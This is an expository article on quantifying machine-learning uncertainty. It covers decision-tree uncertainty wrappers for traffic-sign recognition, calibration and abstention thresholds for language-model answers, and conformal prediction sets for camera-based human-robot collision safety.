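Suppose a leaf for dry daylight contains 1,000 calibration images and the network misreads three of them. The observed error rate is 0.3%, and the exact binomial upper limit at 99% confidence is about 1.0%. Every sign the network later reads in dry daylight is assigned this same 1% limit.

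Requiring more confidence raises the limit. At 99.9% confidence, the same three errors give a limit of about 1.3%. Small leaves have even higher limits. A leaf with 200 images and no errors still has a limit of 3.4% at 99.9% confidence. Splitting the images into ever more specific conditions therefore eventually raises the limits.

High confidence also matters because a tree has many leaves, and the limit for any of them could be too low. If a tree has 100 leaves, each with a limit at 99% confidence, on average up to one leaf per tree may have a true error rate above its limit. At 99.9%, the average is at most one leaf in every ten such trees.

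### Signs outside the operating conditions

No leaf limit applies to a sign unlike those in the calibration set, so the wrapper has a second part that estimates whether the input lies within the operating conditions. Kläs and Jöckel illustrate this in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* with three readings of a 50 speed limit sign, all at 99.99% confidence.

| Location | Rain | Upper limit on the error |
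|---|---|---|
| New York, outside the operating conditions | None | 100% |
| Mannheim, Germany | None | 0.2% |
| Mannheim, Germany | 7 mm per hour | 1.7% |

The network gives the same answer each time. In New York the upper limit on error is 100%, so the wrapper offers no assurance, though the answer may still be right. Supporting the 0.2% limit for dry weather would take about 4,600 independent calibration images without an error.

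Often the second part can only give a probability that the input is outside the operating conditions. Let s be an upper limit on that probability, and q the limit from the leaf. A cautious calculation counts every reading outside the operating conditions as wrong, which gives a combined limit u:

u = s + (1 − s) × q

With s = 0.5% and q = 1%, the combined limit is about 1.5%. If s is 100%, u is also 100%. If each limit holds with 99% confidence, both hold together with at least 98% confidence.

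It is easy to check whether a GPS position is inside a border, but harder to detect a new camera or an unfamiliar type of sign. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) applies a more general method, SafeML, to German traffic signs. SafeML compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. One measure of the difference, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 50% of the training images but 80% of the recent ones are below a certain brightness, the distance is at least 0.3.

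A distance of 0.3 does not mean a 30% probability. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, in *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning*, have extended the approach to convert the distance into an uncertainty figure, but this conversion is harder to justify than a leaf limit because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the operating conditions. The comparison also needs a batch of inputs, and one strange sign among a hundred ordinary ones would hardly change the batch's distribution.

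### Ten images of the same sign

A car's camera usually captures many images of a sign as the car approaches. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested whether combining these images improves the readings and reduces the upper limit on their error. They used 1,307 image series from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public data set, and assigned 522 to training, 392 to calibration and 392 to testing.

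The benchmark does not record the weather, so the researchers added nine kinds of defect to the images, including rain, darkness, haze, motion blur and dirt on the lens. They based the combinations on German weather records and street locations. They put each calibration and test series in 28 such settings, with ten successive images per setting. All the images were within the operating conditions, and they left out the part of the wrapper that checks for this.

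The network misread 7.89% of single images. A majority vote among the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. Some of the improvement by the tenth image came from the sign appearing larger. The vote made no difference for the first two images, because the latest reading decides a tie.

The result of the vote needs its own error estimate. If each of three readings has a 10% chance of being wrong, multiplying gives a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong. This holds only if the errors are independent, and a dirty lens may spoil all three images. Groß and colleagues compared multiplication with other ways of combining the single-image estimates, and with a second decision tree built for series of images.

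They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct reading). A lower score is better. The last column gives the part of the score that comes from estimates below the observed error rate, which are dangerous because they understate the risk of error.

| Estimate for the voted reading | Brier score | Part due to underestimated errors |
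|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Second decision tree | 0.0356 | 0 |

Giving every voted reading the average error rate of 5.57% would result in a Brier score of 0.0526. Taking the highest estimate was safe, but it was therefore less informative than using that single rate for every reading. The product had a slightly better Brier score than the estimate for the latest image but underestimated errors far more, so a good Brier score does not make an estimate safe.

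The second tree uses the conditions in the current image and four facts about the series: the share of readings that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the total certainty of the agreeing readings. The share and the total certainty were enough to reach the best score. For 65.9% of cases, the tree gave an error limit of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. The lowest limit from the single-image wrapper was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases.

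The 99.9% confidence may be overstated, because the 109,760 calibration images came from only 392 series. If the network has trouble with one sign, it may misread many of the 280 images of that sign. If each series counted as one trial, the data would support a limit no lower than about 1.7% at 99.9% confidence, even if the network made no errors. Counting this way is probably too strict, since the simulated weather varied, but treating every image as independent would be too generous. The test results are reassuring because they come from 392 other series, though these share the same benchmark and simulated weather.

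### Does the limit apply to this sign?

Every image in a leaf gets the same error limit. For example, a clean sign and a sign half covered by a sticker might both be photographed in dry daylight. If the tree has no question about stickers, both readings get the dry-weather limit, although the network is much more likely to misread the covered sign. The limit is correct for the average error in the leaf, but someone looking at the covered sign would have good reason not to trust that limit for this reading.

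This is an engineering example of the reference class problem, and the leaves can be quite coarse. In the traffic sign experiment, the single-image wrapper's Brier score was only 9% better than if every image had been given the average error rate. The recorded conditions evidently left out most of what made some images harder than others.

The boundaries between leaves are also artificial. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. If the tree splits at 15 metres, the error estimate may jump even though the image has hardly changed.

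They tried five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes, with about 400,000 cases each for calibration and evaluation. The best was a random forest, which averages many trees. Its Brier score was slightly better than the single tree's (0.119 against 0.122), but half of it came from underestimated errors, compared with about six parts in a million for the single tree. The other four alternatives had worse Brier scores and underestimated errors even more. One likely reason is that a blend of several leaves does not correspond to any one group of cases with counted errors.

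This is a serious disadvantage for a safety argument. The engineer has to show an inspector why the error rate should stay below a certain value. A leaf limit comes with a list of conditions, a number of cases and a number of errors, so the inspector can repeat the count. Gerber and colleagues call a dependable estimate a "justified upper boundary", which is a more modest claim than knowing the exact risk of one image.

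Leaf limits also remain valid when the mix of conditions changes. With the Mannheim figures, a car that sees a tenth of its signs in rain has an overall limit of 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1.7% = 0.35%. If half the signs are in rain, the limit is 0.95%. Temperature scaling lacks this protection, because its single T is fitted to the mix in the calibration set. But the leaf limits fail if the images within a leaf change, for example because stickers become more common, and the check on operating conditions may not detect the change.

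*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the wrapper with a method that produces prediction sets. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, and combining the two methods produced the prediction sets that adapted best to different cases.

The usefulness of a leaf limit also depends on what counts as an error. Groß and colleagues count any wrong sign, so reading 50 as 60 counts the same as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. A limit of 0.72% on all errors also covers the dangerous ones, but it may be far too loose for them. Developers can get a tighter limit by counting dangerous errors separately. But showing with 99.9% confidence that they occur less than once in a million readings would take about 6.9 million independent images with no dangerous errors.

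## Language models: when to give an answer

A sign detector chooses from a fixed list of signs, and its developers know in advance that rain and darkness matter. A language model can be asked about anything and can word its answer in countless ways, so its developers have no short list of conditions under which to count its errors. Most reliability estimates for its answers therefore come from the model's own behaviour. But a language model can also decline to answer, which often does little harm because the user can look elsewhere.

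Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. Someone who saw only one of these replies could take it for a fact, because it is the disagreement between them that shows the model was guessing.

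### Estimating whether an answer is right

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This penalises long answers, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. A bigger problem is that the same answer can be worded in several ways, which splits its probability. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" 30% and "France's capital Paris" 20%, all its probability is on the same city, but no single wording gets more than 50%.

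Another method, called P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as the score. A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "90% sure". This requires no access to its internal probabilities, but the stated numbers tend to be too high. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models and found that their stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum, so it does little to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

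It is also possible to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure that ignores differences in wording:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model judges this.
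3. Calculate the share of the probability that falls in each cluster.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares, which is low if one meaning dominates and high if the answers are scattered.

One of their examples is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. A model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose ten samples come out like this:

| Meaning | Examples of wording | Samples |
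|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | "KRAS G12C", "It targets the G12C form of KRAS" | 6 |
| KRAS G12D | "KRAS G12D", "The drug's target is KRAS G12D" | 3 |
| EGFR | "It targets EGFR" | 1 |

The semantic entropy is:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they had ten different meanings. This version only counts answers, so it works even when a developer doesn't reveal token probabilities. The standard version weights each answer by its probability, and the two performed similarly.

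The clustering can separate answers that agree. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year, but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in different clusters and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

Entropy is also a property of the question more than of any one answer. If nine of ten samples agree, the entropy is a fairly low 0.33, even if the user sees the one that differs.

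Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on five sets of questions with six models. They report the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Reliability estimate | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

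Even semantic entropy ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round. These figures also come from older Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, released in 2023. P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger, so the methods may rank differently on current models.

### What later training does to confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if scaling all the confident predictions up or down would fit the text better, training should already have made that change. Later training rewards answers that people prefer, and nothing in it keeps the probabilities calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less so afterwards.

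Moon measured the effect in four families of open models with three to eight billion parameters, whose developers had published the intermediate versions. During preference training, the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Preference training had inflated the scores, but they still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, and temperature scaling removed almost all of the difference. The four families are related, so this may not be true of every model.

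An exaggerated score still can't be used as a probability. Moon tested models under a rule that gives 75% credit for declining a question. Models that answered whenever their raw P(True) was above 75% did worse than they would have by declining every question. The P(True) scores had to be recalibrated on questions with known answers. For one model, 100 such questions were too few to beat declining everything, but 200 were enough.

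### The cost of a wrong answer

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, and suppose a right answer costs nothing. Answering then has an average cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error, so it is worth answering only if:

1 − p < cost of declining / cost of an error

Moon traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970. A model that can decline to answer has what engineers call a *reject option*. If an editor needs 4 minutes to look up a date but 40 minutes to find and correct a wrong one, the model should give a date only when the chance that it is wrong is below 10%.

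Most tests of language models set this ratio to 1, because they give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero. Guessing can then only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is:

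p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 for 75%.) This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and an error loses 1/(1 − t), so the ratio of the first loss to the second is 1 − t.

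To see what the thresholds do, suppose a calibrated model is given 1,000 questions. Its confidence is 98% on 400 of them, 85% on 200, 60% on 200 and 30% on the last 200.

| Answers only above | Answers given | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 258 | 25.8% | 484 | −32 | −1,580 |
| 50% | 800 | 118 | 14.8% | 564 | 328 | −380 |
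| 75% | 600 | 38 | 6.3% | 524 | 448 | 220 |
| 90% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 384 | 368 | 320 |

The best score for each penalty is in the row with the matching threshold. A threshold of 75% leads to an error rate below 25%, because the threshold applies to the least certain answer the model gives, and most of its answers are much more certain than that. Anyone who sets the threshold at 94% to get an error rate of about 6% would lose 200 answers unnecessarily.

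### The detector makes mistakes too

Declining a question amounts to flagging the answer as probably wrong, so we can measure the precision and recall of declining. At the 75% threshold, the model in the table declines 400 questions. It would have got 220 of them wrong, so the precision is 55%. It would have made 258 errors if it had answered every question, so the recall is 85%. Raising the threshold to 90% increases the recall to 97% but lowers the precision to 42%, meaning most of the withheld answers would have been right.

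Precision also depends here on the base rate of wrong answers. If a better model gets only 5% of the questions wrong, and the detector keeps its 85% recall and 24% false alarm rate, its precision drops to about 16%. A detector that looks useful on a weak model can therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful on a strong one, even if it separates right from wrong answers just as well.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple detector on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether the answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and declined to answer if they weren't. The published scores let us estimate how many answers per 100 questions were right and how many were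 wrong.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Recall of the check | Precision of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 68% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 68% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33% | 77% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models but only a third from Claude Opus 4.5. That model already declined about a third of the questions without the check, perhaps including many on which its answers would have disagreed. Every model lost some right answers, so all four would score lower with the check on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, all four scored higher with it.

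### Telling a model the threshold

To decide whether to answer, a model needs to know the penalty for a wrong answer as well as estimate its chance of being right. When Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each question, all four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero without the consistency check, so it would have done better by declining every question. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at the 3-point penalty, and fewer than 90% at the 9-point penalty.

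Smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. When Moon added a line telling models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the share of questions they declined rose from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. The models declined more because of the instruction's wording, so the higher rate doesn't show that they had become more careful.

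Confidence still influences what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B, given no threshold, tended to decline to answer when its confidence was below about 39%. That internal cut-off may not be the one the user wants. When the researchers stated a threshold, the model gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have had.

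Moon also trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 50%, the model answered 31% of questions. At 30% it should have answered more, but it answered only 17%. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, which rose to over 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". The same training worked better on another model, so the failure may not be general.

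The more dependable approach is to apply the threshold outside the model. A separate program can recalibrate P(True) and withhold any answer that falls below the threshold. In Moon's tests this gave the following averages:

| Threshold | Answer rate | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

The answer rate falls as the threshold rises. When forced to answer, these models were right only about 35% to 61% of the time, which is why few answers passed the strictest threshold.

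### Guaranteeing an error rate

Chow's rule requires someone to set penalties for errors and for declining to answer, which can be hard. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead set the highest acceptable error rate among the answers given, then look for a threshold that keeps errors within that rate with a stated probability. They tested the method on image classifiers, but it can also be used for a language model because it needs only a confidence score and a record of which answers were right.

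The user collects m questions with known answers, runs the model on them, and sorts its answers by confidence. A program then tries a threshold in the middle of the list. It counts the errors among the answers above the threshold and calculates the exact binomial upper limit on their error rate. If the limit is below the target, the program lowers the threshold so that the model answers more questions. If not, it raises the threshold. Each step halves the remaining range, so about log₂ m steps are enough.

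Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. The method therefore divides the allowed probability of failure, δ, by the number of steps. With 1,000 questions there are ten steps, so 95% overall confidence requires 99.5% confidence at each step.

In the earlier table, the model made 8 errors in its 400 most confident answers, an observed rate of 2%. If those were the calibration results, the upper limit on the error rate, at 99.5% confidence, would be about 4.6%. To guarantee an error rate below 2%, the model could make at most 8 errors in more than 900 answers.

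Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection to set their thresholds and about as many to test them. The network got about 6.5% of the photographs wrong when it had to label all of them. With a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, it labelled 78.6% of the test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it labelled 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

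The method uses the confidence score only to rank the answers, so the score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. If the ranking is poor, the model will answer fewer questions, or the method may fail to reach the target. The user therefore needs to check the upper limit that the method reports, because it may not match the target.

The stricter condition, which is the usual one for a binomial limit, is that the calibration questions must be independent and come from the same mix as the questions in use. Moon's external threshold had no formal guarantee, but it shows how much the mix matters. Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, with a threshold of 75%. The models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had declined every question. When Moon calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the models were too cautious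 instead.

The guarantee is also an average over all the answers given, so questions that matter more, such as those about drug doses, need their own calibration set and threshold.

*Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2023) offers a variant for cases that arrive in a batch. It scores each prediction so that, in a batch of n cases, the predictions scoring at least λ contain n × (1 − λ) errors on average. If 400 of 1,000 predictions score at least 0.99, about 10 of the 400 should be wrong, or 2.5%. A score of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that a prediction has a 99% chance of being right. The method can also control precision, by calibrating only on cases that the model labels positive. It can't be used on questions that arrive one at a time, because the error rate depends on how many others in the batch score as high. In tests on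 ten mostly small data sets with two possible answers, its estimates matched the actual accuracy almost perfectly.

### When the model is wrong every time

Semantic entropy detects errors that vary from one sample to the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0, the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such consistent errors, which can come from misconceptions in the training data or from systematic faults in reasoning. P(True) may not catch them either, since it uses the model that made the error to check the answer.

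The two kinds of error probably have different origins. Kalai and colleagues show that after its first stage of training, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives should be invented. The model can't learn birthdays from a pattern, so its invented answers tend to vary, and repeated sampling can expose them. But a popular misconception may appear thousands of times, and the model can learn it as firmly as a fact.

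The consistency check gives a rough idea of how common repeated errors are. About a third of the wrong answers from three of the models passed it, compared with two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Some may have passed because the model misjudged whether its two answers agreed. But two independent guesses at an obscure date would rarely match, so the model must have tended to repeat many of these errors.

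Farquhar and colleagues suggest cross-examining the model by rewording the question or changing some of its details. This could expose an answer that depends on the wording, but would probably not expose a well-learned misconception. A classifier trained on the model's internal state can in principle learn to recognise repeated errors, because people have labelled them as wrong. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, though, it did worse than semantic entropy overall, and worse still when the questions came from a different data set than its training examples.

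Step-by-step reasoning helps models avoid some systematic errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. For factual questions, a model can search for sources, and several studies have found that this reduces errors. But the model can repeat a mistake it finds in a source, and if the search turns up nothing useful, a test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing.

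Calibration on questions with known answers does count these errors. Suppose the 8 wrong answers among the model's 400 most confident ones are all misconceptions with the top confidence score. The 2% error rate and its upper limit of 4.6% both include them. But raising the threshold would not remove them, because they score as high as the best correct answers. Finding them requires evidence from outside the model, such as a reference work or a person who knows the subject.

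## Robots beside people: from prediction sets to failures per hour

A language model can decline to answer when its confidence is low. The nearest equivalent for a robot arm is to stop, but a person can reach into its path while it is slowing down. The arm's control program therefore has to allow for everywhere the person might be before the arm stops.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, do this with cameras and two neural networks. They aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, a limit taken from ISO 13849-1, an international standard that grades machine safety functions in performance levels from a to e. Robots that work beside people commonly have to reach level d, which covers rates from one dangerous failure in ten million hours to one in a million.

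A million hours is 114 years, and by the rule of three, a direct test would take three million hours without a failure. The researchers instead calculated the failure rate from how often a prediction is wrong and how often a wrong prediction leads to a collision.

### Checking that the robot can stop

The first network finds 13 of the person's joints in the camera images, and the program works out their 3D positions. The second network uses the last two seconds of movement (50 poses at 25 images a second) to predict the next 0.4 seconds (ten poses). It also estimates how uncertain each predicted position is. A calibration step turns that estimate into a sphere that should contain the joint.

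A safety program called SARA shield joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules that enclose the parts of a person's body. It then plans the robot's next small movement, followed by a complete stop, and checks whether any part of the robot could touch a capsule during either. If no part could, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed the check, which also ends in a stop.

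Earlier systems of this kind assume that any part of the body can move at 2 metres a second in any direction, a speed taken from another standard, ISO 13855. After 0.4 seconds this adds 80 cm to the radius of every sphere, so the robot often stops for people who were not going to touch it. Smaller spheres let the robot keep working, but if a hand is outside its sphere, the program may approve a movement that hits the hand.

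### Split conformal prediction

The researchers set the size of the spheres with split conformal prediction, which builds prediction sets around the output of any model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure:

1. Run the model on n calibration cases and give each one a score that is higher the further the prediction was from the truth.
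2. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, where a miss means that the set does not contain the true answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every answer that would score q or less.

Suppose the score is the distance between the predicted and actual position of a wrist, with 99 calibration cases and an α of 0.1. Since 100 × 0.9 = 90, the radius of the prediction set is the 90th smallest calibration error. If that error is 12 cm, the prediction set for a new case is a sphere with a radius of 12 cm around the predicted position.

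For a classifier, the score can be one minus the softmax value of the true answer. If q is 0.9, the set includes every answer with a softmax value of at least 10%. The traffic sign network that gave 87% to a limit of 50, 12% to 80 and 2% to 60 would then output "50 or 80".

The proof is short. Add the new case's score to the 99 calibration scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside). The set contains the true answer exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. In general, with k for the position in step 3:

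P(the set contains the true answer) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The last step holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The proof holds even if the model is poor. A poor model has large errors on the calibration cases, which makes q large and the sets wide. Thumm and colleagues' network had an average error of 69 mm when predicting 0.4 seconds ahead, against 57 to 59 mm for four existing models, although the comparison is inexact because their network predicts fewer joints. The higher error makes the network's spheres larger than they might be.

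Guaranteeing a very low miss rate requires a lot of calibration data. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the position is (n + 1) × 0.9999, rounded up. With 5,000 calibration cases, that gives about 5,000.5, which rounds up to 5,001. The list has only 5,000 scores, so no finite sphere is large enough for the guarantee. At least 9,999 cases are needed. With exactly that many, the position is 10,000 × 0.9999 = 9,999, so q is the largest error in the calibration set.

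The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the true coverage is between about 85% and 94% for nine calibration sets out of ten. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps the coverage between 88% and 92%. With 9,999 independent cases and a target of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above the target, and a 5% chance that it is above 3 in 10,000. The 5% figure follows from the rule of three, since none of the calibration errors was larger than q.

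For the robot, Thumm and colleagues divide each error by the standard deviation that the network estimated for that joint. A q of 6 then means a radius of six estimated standard deviations, so a hand in plain view gets a smaller sphere than one hidden behind a box. They calculate a separate q for each of the 13 joints at each of the ten time steps.

Without calibration, the size of each sphere would depend on the network's own estimate of the spread of its errors. If the errors followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with that spread, a radius of 4.6 standard deviations would cover 99.99% of joint positions. In the test, spheres of that size missed 68 joint positions in 10,000 instead of the expected one. The calibrated spheres missed 1.6 in 10,000.

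The coverage guarantee applies only to the quantity used for calibration. Thumm and colleagues cite a method that calibrates its predictions of human movement inside a network's internal representation. The method aimed for 95% coverage, but its developers measured 79% for actual body positions, which are what matter for collisions.

### Coverage for this person and this pose

Coverage of 99.99% is an average over the people and poses the robot meets. If a worker stumbles in one of every 10,000 predictions, the spheres could miss every stumble and still reach the target, as long as they were right the rest of the time.

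A guarantee for each individual case, called conditional coverage, would prevent this. But *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) recounts proofs by Vovk in 2012 and by Lei and Wasserman in 2014 that no useful method can provide it without assumptions about the data. An exact pose almost never occurs twice, so the calibration set contains no other case with this one. If everyone in this pose, or very close to it, made some extraordinary movement next, the calibration set would almost certainly look the same as if they did not, provided the range of poses was narrow enough.

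A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every pose, in every possible population, must allow for any movement that could follow the pose. Its prediction sets must therefore include each conceivable position at least 90% of the time, so their average size is infinite. If similar poses lead to similar movements, coverage for each pose can approach 90% as the data grow. Developers then have to defend that assumption, and they lose the guarantee for a finite calibration set.

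Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee, that coverage holds in every group above a certain size, without naming the groups in advance. A crude way to get 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases is to allow only 0.5% misses overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. For the robot, a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases would require at most 1 in 100,000 overall, and at least 99,999 calibration cases.

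### Groups, classes and miss rates

Developers can calibrate each group separately if they name the groups in advance. *CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested this on the records of 4.04 million road crashes in Texas. Seven models predicted how badly a driver was hurt, on a five-level scale. With one threshold for everyone, all seven reached 90% coverage overall, but one model's prediction sets contained the recorded injury level for only 37% of the drivers who had not worn a seat belt or other restraint.

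Rafe and Das then calibrated separately in four groups of drivers. Coverage was between 89.8% and 90.7% for every model in every group, but the sets for motorcyclists and unrestrained drivers grew to an average of 3.6 to 4.6 of the five injury levels. A set with nearly every level in it barely narrows down the injury, though its size does show that the model cannot predict injuries well in that group. This was not visible with the single threshold.

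Calibrating separately for each group requires enough cases from every group. Rafe and Das report that in their earlier work on survey data, with 32 to 355 cases per group, separate calibration worsened the balance between fairness and efficiency. A robot developer who wanted a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for tall workers, short workers and workers in loose clothing would need at least 9,999 calibration cases from each group.

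Developers can also calibrate separately for each true answer, which guarantees a minimum recall. Suppose a detector labels each image "person" or "no person". If developers set the threshold for "person" using only images of people, with an α of 5%, the prediction set will include "person" for at least 95% of new images of people. A robot that slows down whenever the set includes "person" then has a recall of at least 95%. Its precision could still be very low, because this threshold doesn't limit how often the set includes "person" for an empty scene.

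Where one image contains many positives, such as the pixels of a tumour, the developers may prefer to limit the share that the model misses. Conformal risk control does this. Lowering the decision threshold flags more pixels, so the missed share can only fall or stay the same. The method picks the highest threshold at which the average missed share over n calibration images, R, satisfies:

R ≤ α − (1 − α) / n

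This is the same as adding one imaginary image on which the model misses everything, and requiring the average over all n + 1 images to be at most α. With 1,000 images and a limit of 10%, the calibration average has to be 9.91% or lower. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and fewer than 9,999 images, the calibration average would have to be negative, so at least 9,999 images are needed, as before.

The limit applies to the average over images, so a model could miss a small tumour completely and make up for it on larger ones. As Huang (2026) stresses in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, the limit also holds only on average over calibration sets. A risk-controlling prediction set instead keeps the true average below the limit with a chosen probability. Huang tested both methods on image segmentation, limiting the average over the worst images and aiming to stay within the limit for 80% of calibration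 sets. Risk-controlling prediction sets met this target, but the method that holds only on average broke the limit for more than 20% of calibration sets.

### Why video frames are weak evidence

The proof assumes that the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank. This requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent cases from a single source are exchangeable, but the frames of a video are not, because a shuffled video is easy to tell from the original.

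In the robot study, each prediction uses 50 poses and the next uses 49 of the same poses, so failures tend to occur in consecutive predictions. At 25 predictions a second, a camera could collect 9,999 calibration cases, enough to satisfy the formula, in less than seven minutes. But so short a recording of one person's movements can hardly show what happens once in 10,000 predictions among workers in general.

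Thumm and colleagues used Human3.6M, a public set of recordings of people with measured joint positions. They trained the networks on five people, calibrated the spheres on half of the recordings of a sixth, and tested them on a seventh. They aimed for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and measured 1.6 in 10,000. The difference may come from the change of person, luck in the calibration sample, or both, and a single test subject is not enough to tell which.

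One response is to treat a whole recording as a single case and score it by its largest error. The frames within a recording can then depend on each other in any way, because the proof only requires the recordings to be exchangeable. The guarantee is also stronger, since the sets must contain the person throughout a new recording. But 99 recordings can only support a miss rate per recording of 1% or higher, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 recordings. The spheres must also be larger to cover the worst moment in a recording.

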